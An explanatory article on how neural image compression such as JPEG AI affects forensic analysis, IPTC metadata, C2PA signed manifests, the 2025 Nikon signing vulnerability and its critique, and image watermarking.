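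Forgery-detection tools seem to work better on these images. Hofer describes a master's thesis in which Christian Mayr tested the tools in Amped Authenticate, a program that law enforcement agencies use, on images compressed with mozjpeg. Most were robust, but one that estimates the rounding table from an earlier save and one that detects double compression failed under certain conditions. Mayr had replaced mozjpeg's own rounding tables with standard ones to isolate the effect of the changed values, so some tools that passed might still fail on the encoder's normal output.

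Hofer's remedy is to identify the encoder before running any other test. Her best detector recognised mozjpeg's changes with 98 to 100 percent accuracy at every quality setting she tried. Two simpler detectors failed after certain combinations of repeated saves, a serious weakness for pictures from the web. Still, the principle is sound and also applies to neural codecs, because an examiner who knows which codec handled a picture can leave out the tests that the codec makes unreliable.

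### Recognising JPEG AI in the pixels

If a picture is still in a JPEG AI file, the format identifies the codec. The codec is harder to identify once software has decoded the picture and saved it in another format. Researchers have developed methods to detect HiFiC and JPEG AI compression from the pixels, and have proposed three cues for JPEG AI, each suited to a different task.

Examiners can detect JPEG AI compression from colour, because the way the codec processes colour makes the red, green and blue values depend on one another in ways that they do not in uncompressed photographs. To find out whether a picture has been through JPEG AI more than once, they can compress it again and measure how much it changes, since each further pass changes it less. Investigators already use a similar method for JPEG, saving a picture repeatedly to see how soon its blocks stop changing.

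Rounding in the latent representation also helps to distinguish a compressed photograph from a generated image. The examiner runs the picture through JPEG AI's analysis network and looks for the effects of this rounding, which appear in photographs compressed with JPEG AI but not in images straight from a generator. This test could clear some photographs that a deepfake detector has wrongly flagged. It cannot prove that a picture is genuine, however, because a generated image shows the same effects once someone compresses it with JPEG AI.

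An examiner can explain what each of these cues measures, which is an advantage over a trained detector that outputs only a score. But the cues are specific to particular codecs, so a negative result does not rule out a codec that nobody has studied.

### Three questions for an examiner

An editor or lawyer who doubts a picture may want to know whether a neural codec processed it, whether a person edited it, or whether the codec changed a particular detail. Forensic software is more reliable for some of these questions than for others, and people can easily mistake the answer to one for the answer to another.

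It is easiest to establish whether a neural codec processed the picture. The file format may settle this. If it doesn't, traces of a known codec can provide good evidence, at least in the laboratory, but resizing and re-saving will make them harder to find. Even proof that a neural codec was used does not show whether the picture is accurate.

Neural compression makes it harder to tell whether a person edited a picture, because the codec weakens the usual evidence and can imitate signs of fakery. Examiners can instead check whether shadows, reflections and perspective obey the laws of physics. These checks do not depend on compression statistics, but Hofer warns that they may still lead to wrong conclusions, because a codec can alter the details they depend on. Miscompressions typically affect very small areas, so a single odd shadow a few pixels wide would be weak evidence of editing, while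 a person lit from the wrong side from head to foot would be much stronger evidence.

An examiner usually cannot tell from the picture alone whether the codec changed a particular digit or tattoo. In *Polished pixels*, Bergmann, Moussa and Rieß (2026) warn that AI compression can produce attractive pictures of questionable value for identifying people. According to Hofer, their failure cases include altered tattoos and clothes with missing or invented details. The risk depends on the material. Hofer also cites Cardenuto and colleagues, who found that neural compression did not reduce the evidential value of medical images in scientific papers compared with conventional compression at the same bitrate. That finding does not help an examiner decide whether compression changed a particular numeral on a jacket.

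An examiner who has the original can test whether the codec caused the change by compressing the original again with the same software and settings. If the 8 turns into a 6 again, the codec is enough to explain the change without tampering. If it doesn't, the result is less clear, because a different decoder or machine may have produced a slightly different picture.

A recorded processing history makes this experiment possible. Even without the original, a record of the codec, bitrate and decoder shows whether the image was neurally compressed and which forensic tests to distrust. It would also help with photographs straight from the camera. *fifty shades of fake* (2026), from Amped Software, which sells forensic tools, warns that even camera-original files are no longer automatically trustworthy, because AI processing may alter them before an investigator receives them.

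## Metadata fields that record how an image was made

The image file is the natural place to record how an image was processed. News photographs have carried metadata, stored as text and codes, since the 1990s. But the standard fields cannot record neural compression well, and most photographs on news sites contain no metadata.

### Exif, IPTC and XMP

Cameras and phones write Exif, one of three common containers for photo metadata, when they take a picture. It usually includes the date and time, the camera model, the exposure settings and, if the owner allows it, the GPS position. Camera makers and their industry bodies control the standards for this kind of technical data.

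Photographers and picture desks fill in the metadata that a camera does not supply, such as who is in the picture and who owns the rights. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), whose members include news agencies, publishers and software companies, issued its Information Interchange Model (IIM) for this information in 1991. Adobe soon built some of the model's fields into Photoshop. IPTC recommends including at least a caption, the photographer's name, the copyright owner, a copyright notice, a credit line and the date.

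Adobe introduced XMP, now an ISO standard, in 2001. IIM identifies its fields by number and limits their length, so a photographer's name can have only about 32 characters. XMP stores named fields as text with practically no length limit, and other organisations can define their own fields. Editing programs write XMP into the image file, or into a separate "sidecar" file for RAW files that cannot hold metadata.

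The name "IPTC" is confusing because people use it for both the old IIM container and the fields that IPTC defines, which programs can store in either IIM or XMP. The oldest fields can be in both, and software has to keep the two copies the same. Newer fields, including all those that describe how an image was made, exist only in XMP. A program that reads only IIM will therefore show the photographer's name but miss a declaration that AI was involved.

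IPTC's user guide includes a sample record for a staff photographer at an invented newspaper. The caption describes a farmer planting leeks and onions by hand, and other fields give the farm, the town, the caption writer and the terms of use. The record lists the picture's source as a digital camera, but its instructions field describes a scan of a colour negative, for which IPTC has a different code. Since the standard's own guide contains this mistake, busy picture desks will probably make similar ones.

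### The digital source type codes

The field with the wrong code in that sample is called Digital Source Type. IPTC introduced the codes in 2008 to distinguish camera files from scans of prints and film, then extended them in 2022 as generative AI spread. IPTC's *Digital Source Type* gives the official definitions. Six of the codes matter for photographs of real events:

| Code | What it covers | Added |
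|---|---|---|
| digitalCapture | a real scene recorded with a digital camera or other device | 2008 |
| computationalCapture | several frames of a real scene, merged automatically by signal processing or non-generative AI | 2024 |
| humanEdits | changes made by people with non-generative tools | 2024 |
| algorithmicallyEnhanced | changes made by an algorithm that a person started or configured, with the main content unchanged | 2022 |
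| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | changes made with a generative AI model, such as filling in or extending a picture | 2023 |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | media created by an AI model trained on captured content | 2022 |

Some of the codes record where a picture came from, while others record what happened to it later. A photograph can easily need one of each, but IPTC's *About the Standard* (2024) allows only one value per image. Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their pages to search engines, has adopted the codes, but its page on them, *IPTCDigitalSourceEnumeration*, does not treat them as mutually exclusive in general. The page also shows that fewer than 1,000 web domains were using the codes in July 2026.

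### One photograph, four processing steps

Suppose a reporter photographs a protest with a phone, and the phone merges several exposures to keep detail in both the bright sky and the dark street. This technique is called high dynamic range (HDR). The right code is computationalCapture, whose definition mentions HDR. Even this choice is not certain, because IPTC's user guide also gives a smartphone photo as an example of digitalCapture, and many phones merge frames by default.

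The reporter then runs an AI noise filter. This edit fits algorithmicallyEnhanced, since a person started the filter and the scene stays the same. The guide's example is the "denoise" feature in Google Photos, which it says may or may not use generative AI. But compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia also covers enhancement with a generative model, so a generative noise filter fits both codes. Software makers will have to pick one, and different makers may pick different codes for the same kind of edit.

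Next, a designer uses generative fill to extend the sky for a magazine cover. The guide lists this kind of tool under compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia. The new code replaces the old one, so the file no longer shows that a phone merged several frames or that anyone reduced the noise. If the designer then sharpens the picture in a program that always records the latest step, the program will replace the code again with algorithmicallyEnhanced, removing the only sign that the sky was generated.

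Since 2019, editors have been able to mark a region of a picture and attach any IPTC field to it, so the sky, for example, could have its own source type. Cropping or resizing can leave the marked region in the wrong place, and IPTC advises caution in relying on it.

Finally, the reporter's messaging app compresses the picture with a neural codec when sending it to another newsroom. None of the six codes fits this step well.

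The closest value is algorithmicallyEnhanced, but its definition requires a person to have started or configured the change, and the sender of a message doesn't choose the codec. The main content must also stay the same, which the app cannot guarantee. In the Paris photograph, for example, compression removed people from the lawn. A changed digit on a jacket is a harder case because it arguably leaves the main content intact.

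The wording of trainedAlgorithmicMedia could also cover neural compression. A neural decoder computes every pixel with a model trained on photographs, so its output is arguably media created by an AI model trained on captured content. IPTC is very unlikely to have meant this, because it names the code "Created using Generative AI" and its guide's examples are deepfake videos and pictures made from text prompts. This is only an interpretation of the definitions, since IPTC's vocabulary and guide do not mention compression and IPTC does not appear to have ruled on the question.

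A wrong value in this field could harm an honest photographer. Instagram appears to use the field to decide which pictures to label as AI-generated. If a messaging app wrote trainedAlgorithmicMedia into every photograph it compressed, genuine news pictures might get that label when someone posted them there.

It would be better to record compression separately and leave the source type unchanged. Compression doesn't change where a picture came from, and it happens so often that a code for it would soon replace more important ones. IPTC's specification also deliberately leaves technical metadata to camera makers and other bodies, so a field for the codec would fit better in Exif or in the file format. Until one exists, a sender who knows about the compression can mention it in IPTC's free-text Instructions field, which may include technical information for the recipient. "Check numbers against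 the original" would be a useful entry. But information about which codec ran is much more likely to be available to the app than to the sender.

### The AI fields added in 2025

IPTC has since added fields that describe AI use in more detail. Version 2025.1 of its photo standard, which IPTC (2025) released in November of that year, has four new ones:

- **AI System Used** names the AI engine or model that generated the image.
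- **AI System Version Used** gives its version, if known.
- **AI Prompt Information** holds the instructions that someone gave the system.
- **AI Prompt Writer Name** names the person who wrote them, who does not count as the image's creator.

ExifTool, a free program that many professionals use to read and write metadata, already supported the new fields before the end of October 2025.

All four definitions concern AI-generated images. IPTC's *Draft for public comment new photo metadata fields for AI-generated content* (2025) had the same focus, and its use cases included comparing how different systems handle the same prompt. The guide's example is a picture of a robot drawing in a garden, and the fields contain the prompt and the name Bing Image Creator.

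An app could enter a codec's name under AI System Used, but by IPTC's definition this would declare that the codec generated the photograph. No field records the bitrate, quality setting or decoder, which an examiner would need to repeat the compression. IPTC also recommends leaving the Creator field empty for AI-generated images, so a program that applied this advice to a compressed news photograph would delete the photographer's name.

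No 2026 version has filled the gap. In August 2026, IPTC's version history still listed 2025.1 as the newest.

### What a JPEG AI file can record

A JPEG AI file's format identifies its codec, but it is less clear whether the file also keeps the photographer's metadata. According to ISO/IEC's public summary, the file format standard extends existing formats to hold JPEG AI data, but the summary does not mention Exif, XMP or a record of the encoder's settings. Existing formats such as HEIF can hold both Exif and XMP, so a JPEG AI file built on one of them could too, though an app would still have to write the metadata.

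A JPEG AI file must contain whatever a decoder needs to rebuild the picture, but it cannot show which of the format's three synthesis networks the recipient's device will use, so only the receiving app can record which one was used.

If the app then saves the picture as an ordinary JPEG, even the name of the codec is lost. To preserve it, the app would have to write a short note into the new file recording the codec and its version, the bitrate and the synthesis network. The note would take up a few dozen bytes, which is negligible even in a heavily compressed photograph, and would give an examiner who has the original most of what they need to repeat the compression.

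### How much metadata survives publication

An image keeps its metadata only if every program that re-saves it copies them. Software that recompresses an image decodes the pixels and writes a new file, which lacks the old metadata unless the software carries them over. An app that uses neural compression could therefore change a detail and discard the record of the image's history in the same operation.

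IPTC's Metawatch crawler measures how often metadata reach the public. Each month it examines the main photograph in up to 20 recent articles from each of several hundred news publishers. In November 2026, the crawler analysed 7,350 images from 477 publishers, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026). Only 9.9 percent of the images had any IPTC data, and 377 publishers had none on any image. About 40 images (0.54 percent) had a signed C2PA record.

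Published images almost never include the fields about AI. IPTC's *Per-field breakdown*, which covers an earlier crawl, found the photographer's name in 7.1 percent of 6,766 images but a digital source type in only one image. None had any of the four AI fields. Choosing the right code for neural compression would make little difference to readers as long as publishers deliver almost no codes.

These figures don't show who is responsible for missing metadata. Publishers remove some of it, and so do content delivery networks, which store and resize pictures for fast loading. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) acknowledges that a single download rarely shows whether someone stripped the metadata or nobody wrote it. Photographers and agencies almost certainly fill in more names and captions than reach the web. This is less certain for source types, which are newer and which few people need for their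 daily work.

There has been little progress since 2018, when the French company IMATAG ran a similar survey. It found no embedded metadata in 80 percent of editorial images, compared with 89.3 percent in Metawatch's September 2026 crawl. The share with a credit or copyright notice was 8 percent in 2018 and 7.7 percent in 2026. The two surveys chose their images differently, so small differences between their results mean little.

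Some publishers have shown that images can keep their credit metadata. USA Today had it on none of its images in IMATAG's 2019 update and on 95 percent in the latest comparison. The Washington Post's share fell from 31 percent to zero. IPTC considers the decreases more reliable than the increases because Metawatch checks only the main photograph, which is the most likely to have kept its credit.

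A newsroom may remove this metadata unintentionally. Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact* describes, without giving names, the problems an engineer at a North American news organisation had with C2PA. The software that imported the pictures removed the signed records until its maker agreed to fix it. Then the content management system removed them before publication.

Social media platforms also discard metadata. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted a video from OpenAI's Sora with a signed record of its AI origin. All eight platforms removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was altered or synthetic, and they had to open the description to see this. The test used one video and one kind of record, so it doesn't show what these platforms do with Exif or IPTC fields in photographs.

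Later tests checked whether platforms label AI content, which they can do even if they then delete the metadata. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts across five platforms. Indicator posted more than 200 new images and videos for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

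Much of the difference comes from where companies put the source type. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains that Meta's image generator writes it in XMP, while OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA record. Instagram seems to read only XMP and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest reads both but missed Google's more complex records. IPTC recommends that generators write the source type in both places, which would also make sense for any future note about compression.

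Removing metadata can be reasonable, because it makes files slightly smaller and a GPS position can endanger a photographer's source. A platform could delete the location and keep the credit and processing history, but someone would have to decide which fields to keep. Platforms can also overwrite what a photographer wrote. IPTC's *What does Facebook do with your photo metadata* describes Facebook putting its own values into the Instructions and Job ID fields, so a warning about compression in the Instructions field might not have survived an upload.

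### What unsigned metadata can prove

Anyone can rewrite ordinary Exif, IPTC and XMP data. ExifTool can change this data in many pictures at once, which can help an agency correct a misspelled name but can also help a forger. In some programs, editing the IPTC creation date also changes the date in Exif, so matching dates are not independent evidence.

Unsigned metadata are still a good place to start. An editor can ask the photographer about an odd entry, and an examiner can compare the stated time and place with shadows, weather records and other people's pictures. A contradiction gives them a reason to investigate further, although it may just be a clerical error like the one in IPTC's onion field example.

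The credibility of a metadata entry depends partly on who would gain from a false one. Someone passing off an AI-generated picture as real has no reason to mark it trainedAlgorithmicMedia, so that code is usually believable, but a person who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could add it in seconds. Similarly, someone who had changed a 6 to an 8 by hand could add a note naming a neural compression codec and blame the codec for the change. A reader can infer almost nothing from a missing note, since about nine in ten news photographs reach the web with no metadata.

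A cryptographic signature protects only the parts of the file that it covers. Golaszewski et al. (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, inserted a false GPS location into a signed photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and the signature remained valid. The phone leaves the location unprotected so that people can remove it for privacy, but this also lets them replace it.

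## Signed records of an image's history

The best-known attempt to make an image's history hard to rewrite comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group backed by companies such as Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Its signed record is called a manifest, and apps show it to users as Content Credentials. A manifest can record everything an examiner would want to know about neural compression. But C2PA's standard vocabulary treats compression as a change that doesn't affect a picture's meaning, and neural codecs sometimes do affect it.

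### What a manifest contains

Version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), describes a manifest as a set of assertions, a claim and a signature. An assertion is a statement about the picture, such as which camera took it or what an editor did to it. One assertion must contain the hard binding, a cryptographic hash of the file. A hash is a short code computed from the file's bytes, and changing even one bit produces a different code. The hash must leave out the part of the file that holds the manifest, because adding the manifest would otherwise change the hash.

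The claim lists the assertions and a hash of each. The camera or program then signs the claim with a secret key, and a certificate links that key to the product.

A validator is a program that checks manifests. It verifies the signature on the claim, recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim, then recomputes the hash of the image. An assertion's hash no longer matches if someone has changed the camera model recorded there, and the hard binding fails if someone has changed a pixel. The validator can also check whether the certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list.

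Validating a manifest does not test whether its statements are true, so a staged photograph from a signing camera can still have a valid manifest. C2PA's guiding principles limit validation to checking that provenance data belong to the file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering, and rule out judging the data "good" or "bad". *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes the same distinction: a valid signature proves that nobody has changed the metadata since signing and shows which key signed it.

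In a Japanese blog post, *【C2PA】ffmpegで変換して署名する*, the developer mohhh-ok (2025) describes signing a test video with c2patool, one of C2PA's own tools. The program overwrote the name the developer had given for the signing software but copied the free-text description into the manifest word for word.

The signer is usually a product rather than a person. Since version 2.0, published in January 2024, C2PA has intended its trust list for certificates issued to hardware and software. A manifest may still name the photographer, but the camera's signature does not prove who was holding the camera. Manifests also separate assertions the signer created from those it gathered, and C2PA does not attribute the gathered ones to the signer.

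### One photograph from the camera to a messaging app

Suppose a photojournalist with a signing camera photographs a line of police, and one officer's helmet has the number 48 on it. The camera records a "created" action with the digital source type digitalCapture, adds a thumbnail and a hash of the image, signs the claim and stores the manifest in the JPEG.

A picture editor then crops the photograph. The editing program writes a second manifest, which must begin with the action "opened" and a link to the camera's version as its parent. The action "cropped" follows, along with a hash of the cropped file. The camera's manifest stays in the file, but its hash no longer matches because it was computed from the uncropped picture. The program therefore checks the camera's manifest when it opens the file and stores the result in the second manifest.

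Anyone who receives the cropped picture has to rely on that stored result, unless the photographer has kept the original. If the original is available, an examiner can compute its hash and compare it with the one the camera signed. A match proves that this is the file the camera signed, which settles which version came first.

Next, the newsroom exports a smaller copy for its website, and the program adds the actions "resized" and "transcoded" (re-encoded). Each action can have its own digital source type, so the record can label a noise filter and a generative fill separately, whereas IPTC metadata has a single field for both. The record is still not a full timeline, because actions after the first can be listed in any order and the time given for each action is optional and unverified.

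Finally, a reporter sends the exported picture through a messaging app that supports C2PA and uses a neural codec. The app records the actions "opened" and "transcoded" in the manifest, computes a new hash and signs. Some services already do this with video. According to AWS's *C2PA manifest structure*, Amazon's conversion service MediaConvert names itself in the manifest and records the same two actions.

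If the codec turns the 48 into a 46, the manifest will not show the change. The app computes the hash after compression, so the hard binding covers the 46, and the image passes every check. Changing the number back to 48 would invalidate the manifest.

The manifest would still help an investigator by showing that the picture left the camera intact and that, as far as the programs recorded, it was then only cropped and re-encoded twice. This makes the app a plausible cause of the change and could clear the photographer of suspicion. In a case like the Paris photograph, the camera's thumbnail might also show that there had been people on the lawn, though it would probably be too small to show a number on a helmet.

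The app also needs somewhere to store the manifest. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification lists JPEG, JPEG XT and JPEG XL among the formats that can hold an embedded manifest, but not JPEG AI. It also lists the container format on which HEIF is based, so a JPEG AI file built on HEIF could probably hold one.

### Which action describes neural compression

C2PA defines an editorial transformation as one that alters the "intent or meaning or both" of the content. Its examples of non-editorial transformations include re-encoding and scaling. The table applies the definitions in version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* (May 2025) to the picture with the altered helmet number. Version 2.3 clarified the description of "converted", and version 2.4 followed in April 2026.

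| Action | Definition in version 2.2 | Does it fit the altered picture? |
|---|---|---|
| converted | "The format of the asset was changed." | Only if the format changed, and it leaves out the loss of detail |
| repackaged | new container, same encoding; non-editorial | No, because the codec re-encoded the picture |
| resized | change in dimensions, file size or both | Literally yes, since the file is smaller, but it does not explain how |
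| transcoded | new encoding, including a change of bitrate, resolution or format; non-editorial | It describes the operation correctly but wrongly implies that the meaning is unchanged |
| enhanced | non-editorial improvements such as noise reduction or sharpening | Only if the decoder also enhances the picture |
| edited | general "editorial transformations of the content" | It describes the result correctly but suggests that someone edited the picture |

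The definition of "enhanced" also mentions multi-band compression, which evens out loudness in audio and is unrelated to file size.

The comments in C2PA's software kit for developers, Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.79.4*, exclude from the "transcoded" action any adjustment that would affect the "editorial" meaning of the content. A miscompression changes the meaning by definition. A programmer following the documentation would almost certainly still use "transcoded" because it is the natural choice. The app would then sign a statement that is true of most pictures and false of some, without detecting which ones are false.

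The label "edited" has the opposite problem. C2PA's definition of an editorial transformation doesn't require intent, so a miscompression qualifies. But at the high setting in Hofer and Böhme's dataset, only about one in six JPEG AI pictures contained a miscompression. An app that marked every JPEG AI picture as edited would be wrong about five times out of six, and it would make honest photographers look as if they had tampered with their work.

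There is also an action called "unknown", for cases where the software cannot specify what happened to the file. It doesn't fit either, because the app can specify exactly what it did, even though it cannot determine whether the image's meaning changed.

Validation will not catch a poor choice. The only check specific to "transcoded" is that any link to a parent picture leads to a real entry in the manifest. The validator does not compare the two pictures, and usually it has only the later one.

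Omitting a step can mislead as much as mislabeling one. A program can set the field allActionsIncluded to "true" to declare that it performed only the listed actions. If the field is missing or false, a reader may assume that there were others. Version 2.3 recommends that programs always state whether the list is complete. A messaging app that listed a crop, left out its own compression and set the field to "true" would produce a false record with a valid signature.

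C2PA's format allows a much better record, including the processing history that IPTC's fields cannot properly hold. An action can include a description, the software's name and version, custom parameters and the region of the picture affected. The messaging app could record "transcoded" and add the codec, the bits per pixel, the decoder and a short warning that small details may differ from the original. C2PA lets later programs redact some assertions, for instance to hide a photographer's location, but forbids them to redact actions, so the warning would last as long as the manifest did.

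Its weakness is that every company would word it differently, and a validator from another company might not display custom fields. C2PA could solve this by defining a standard action for neural re-encoding that doesn't guarantee the image's meaning is unchanged. Picture desks could search for this action, and its presence would not imply that anyone had edited the image.

### When a service does not support C2PA

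Many services do not write manifests. When one of them re-encodes a signed photograph, it usually writes a new file without the manifest, as the social media platforms did with The Washington Post's test video. Less often, it copies the old manifest into the new file, and the hash no longer matches because re-encoding has changed the bytes.

The second outcome is worse for the photographer because a validator will report that the file does not match its record, and a reader could easily take this as evidence of tampering. A hash cannot measure how much a file has changed, so an image re-saved at top quality fails the check in the same way as a forgery.

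A missing manifest should arouse less suspicion, since C2PA (2025) describes its system as opt-in. But Kaye and Dixon warn in *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* that the absence of C2PA metadata can itself lower trust in a picture. If newsrooms came to expect manifests, photographers whose apps remove them would be at a disadvantage through no fault of their own. A watermark or fingerprint can sometimes help recover a lost manifest if someone stored a copy.

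Security researchers have described re-signing attacks that exploit the same gap, in which an attacker removes a manifest and attaches a new one with different assertions. The new manifest may be internally consistent, so the useful clues are who signed it and the missing link to a camera. An editor who looks only for a tick or a "valid" message will miss these clues.

### JPEG Trust and criteria for different users

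JPEG Trust, an international standard from the JPEG committee, is meant to accommodate users who may want different things from the same manifest, such as a newspaper and an insurance company. The committee describes it as a framework for recording provenance, authenticity, rights and integrity, and says it can be used with any format in the JPEG family, including JPEG AI.

Its main addition is the trust profile, a set of criteria for judging a picture in a particular situation. Software checks the picture's recorded information against the profile and produces a trust report. A picture desk's profile might require a signature from a known camera and a complete list of actions, and flag any neural re-encoding for a check against the original. A forensic laboratory might accept only the camera file. A website for holiday photos might ignore compression.

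Profiles suit neural compression well because the same step can be harmless for one user and serious for another. The app would record the facts once, and each recipient would decide what they mean. But a profile can test only recorded facts. If the app writes only "transcoded", no profile can distinguish a neural codec from an ordinary JPEG save.

The standard is only partly finished. The committee published Part 1, the core framework, in January 2025 and is preparing a second edition. Part 2, which covers profiles and reports, reached the committee draft stage at the October 2025 meeting, according to JPEG (2025). The draft adds templates and reusable pieces of profiles, so newsrooms, for example, could start from a shared set of rules and adapt it. Part 4, the reference software, reached the same stage at that meeting. In September 2026, the committee still listed both parts, and Part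 3 on watermarking, as under development.

### Cameras, phones and newsrooms

Adoption is low but growing. *Content Credentials* (Wersényi, 2026) found that only a few devices and applications used the technology, and IPTC found C2PA records on fewer than one in a hundred of the news images it crawled.

Nikon introduced signing in August 2025 with an update for its Z6III camera, the company's first product with the feature. Nikon aimed it mainly at media organisations and other users who need a high level of trust. Before taking a picture they want signed, photographers must import a certificate from Nikon's cloud service and turn on Content Credentials. According to Nikon's online manual, the camera can then record its model, the date and time, and the photographer's name.

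Google built signing into the Pixel 10 phone, which C2PA listed as a conforming product at the highest assurance level, but this rating did not guarantee a complete record. Researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) found that the first version complied with the specification but left important metadata, including Exif, out of the signed claim. The announcement of their lecture, UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Talk* (2026), adds that some of their suggestions were later implemented on the phone.

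Phones also have to record processing that happens before the first file exists. In AI-assisted zoom, for example, the model can fill in detail that the lens did not resolve. C2PA requires a digital source type when a camera creates a picture. The code computationalCapture fits if the phone merges several frames with non-generative AI, but if a generative model supplies the lettering on a distant sign, that code is wrong and compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia is more accurate. A phone maker might also record the zoom as "enhanced", which C2PA defines as non-editorial, but invented lettering can change the meaning of a picture just as a miscompression can, and there may be no earlier file to compare it with.

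Many newsrooms will first encounter C2PA as a software problem, as the engineer in Tech Policy Press's account did, because one faulty program between the camera and the website can break the chain of signed records.

C2PA opened a conformance programme in June 2025 to make products more reliable. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says the programme ensures that different products behave consistently and predictably, and points to a public list of those that have passed.

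### How a generated pug got a Nikon signature

A problem with Nikon's service emerged within weeks. In September 2025, Adam Horshack, a photographer and software developer, showed that the Z6III's multiple exposure mode could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. His first demonstration used a photograph of a screenshot. For the second, he generated an image of a pug flying an aeroplane and encoded it in Nikon's RAW format. He inserted the data into a RAW file from a second Z6III that lacked C2PA, then used the multiple exposure mode to obtain a signed picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes the result as an exact digital copy of the generated image.

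The camera signed data that had not come from its sensor, so Horshack did not need to break the cryptography. The signature then protected a false statement about the picture's origin, which a validator could not detect because the hash matched and the key was genuine.

Nikon confirmed the fault and suspended the service, which stopped other users from installing new certificates but left existing ones in place. It then emailed customers about the problem, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon would revoke every certificate it had issued and was working on a fix. The revocation would also affect honest photographers, because it covered the certificates behind their genuine pictures as well as the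 one Horshack had used.

Nikon switched off its own verification page for all its cameras, but it does not control other companies' validators. Some of them continued to accept the falsified images, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When the UMBC researchers and their colleagues returned to the case months later, they found that Adobe's validator still reported the signature on a generated image as valid (Golaszewski et al.). Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

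### The April 2026 critique

The Nikon case is one of several examples in a critique of C2PA that Golaszewski et al. published in April 2026. The eleven authors include Neal Krawetz, who develops forensic software, and Edward Zieglar of the US National Security Agency. They analysed version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of the conformance programme, and used formal methods, which test a protocol's logic mathematically. They consider C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

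Golaszewski et al.'s most serious objection concerns stolen or misused keys. A validator must reject a claim if it finds that the certificate has been revoked, but C2PA makes this check optional for privacy reasons. The only method C2PA permits is an online query about the certificate, which can reveal to the issuer that someone is examining a file signed with it. They argue that a downloadable list of all revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids, would be better. Their point is strong, because a signature means little if a validator accepts a key after its owner has publicly declared it invalid.

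An attacker can also replace an image's trusted timestamp without invalidating the manifest. The timestamp, issued by an outside service, covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp. A genuine photograph of a protest might then appear to have been signed a week after the event. Conforming validators may accept conflicting timestamps for the same picture.

A record without a usable timestamp can also fail validation because its certificate has expired. One image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, and pictures in a news archive need to remain verifiable for much longer.

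Golaszewski et al. also object that the hash leaves out parts of the file, such as the location, which they altered in Pixel 10 Pro pictures. Here security conflicts with privacy. NCC Group's *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* compares their critique with Jacobo Castellanos's research on how provenance records could expose journalists, activists and displaced people to surveillance. Golaszewski et al. accept that people need to remove some data, and propose extra signatures that would allow this without leaving the location open to forgery.

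The researchers also found that conforming validators sometimes contradicted each other about the same picture, including on whether it was AI-generated. They say that certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products, without anyone examining the source code or how the products work. These findings contradict the Content Authenticity Initiative's claim that the certification programme guarantees consistent behaviour, and the Nikon example supports the critics.

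In their April summary, they conclude overall that C2PA meets none of its security goals, but in the February lecture announcement they conceded that it does make assertions tamper-evident. Both statements can be true if the first allows for an attacker with a compromised key and the second does not. For an ordinary picture signed with an uncompromised key, the evidence still supports trusting that nobody has rewritten the list of actions.

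C2PA does not seem to have answered the critique directly. It announced version 2.3 before the critique came out, saying it had improved how it validates data and detects tampering. Golaszewski et al. acknowledge that this version adopted some of their suggestions, but say version 2.4, released the same month as their critique, addressed none of their concerns.

These weaknesses matter less for a notice about compression than for proof of a picture's origin. A messaging app's developer has little reason to lie about which codec the app used. A forger could add an unsigned notice to blame a codec for a change made by hand, but a signed one is harder to fake. An editor can treat a signed notice as good reason to ask for the original. If someone's reputation or liberty depends on the picture, an examiner should also check the certificate's status, run more than one validator and compare the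 recorded dates and places with independent evidence.

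## Watermarks and image fingerprints

A signed notice about compression helps only while it stays attached to the image, and many apps remove it. A watermark stays with every copy because it is part of the pixels, and software can compute a fingerprint from any copy. Either can be used to find the lost manifest that contained the notice. C2PA calls watermarks and fingerprints soft bindings because they tolerate changes that would stop the image from matching the hash in its manifest.

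### Embedding and reading a watermark

Most recent watermarking systems use two neural networks. The encoder takes a photograph and a string of bits, the payload, and adds a faint pattern to the pixels. The decoder later reads the bits from the marked picture without needing the original. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trains such a pair. The marked pictures are compressed, cropped and altered in other everyday ways during training, so the networks learn patterns that survive these changes. The version Google offers to partners carries 136 bits, the equivalent of 17 characters, which is enough for an ID number but not for a caption or an editing history.

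In many systems, a strength setting multiplies the pattern before the encoder adds it to the image. If the pattern would brighten a pixel by 6 steps out of 255 and the strength is 0.15, the pixel changes by 0.9, which rounds to one step. A stronger pattern is easier to read after compression but also easier to see, and a longer payload leaves less of the pattern for each bit. Developers therefore have to trade image quality, robustness and payload size against one another.

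Engineers often measure how visibly a watermark changes an image as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a higher number means a smaller change. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports 48.3 decibels for Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta, at strength 0.15. This is a typical change of about one step out of 255 per pixel.

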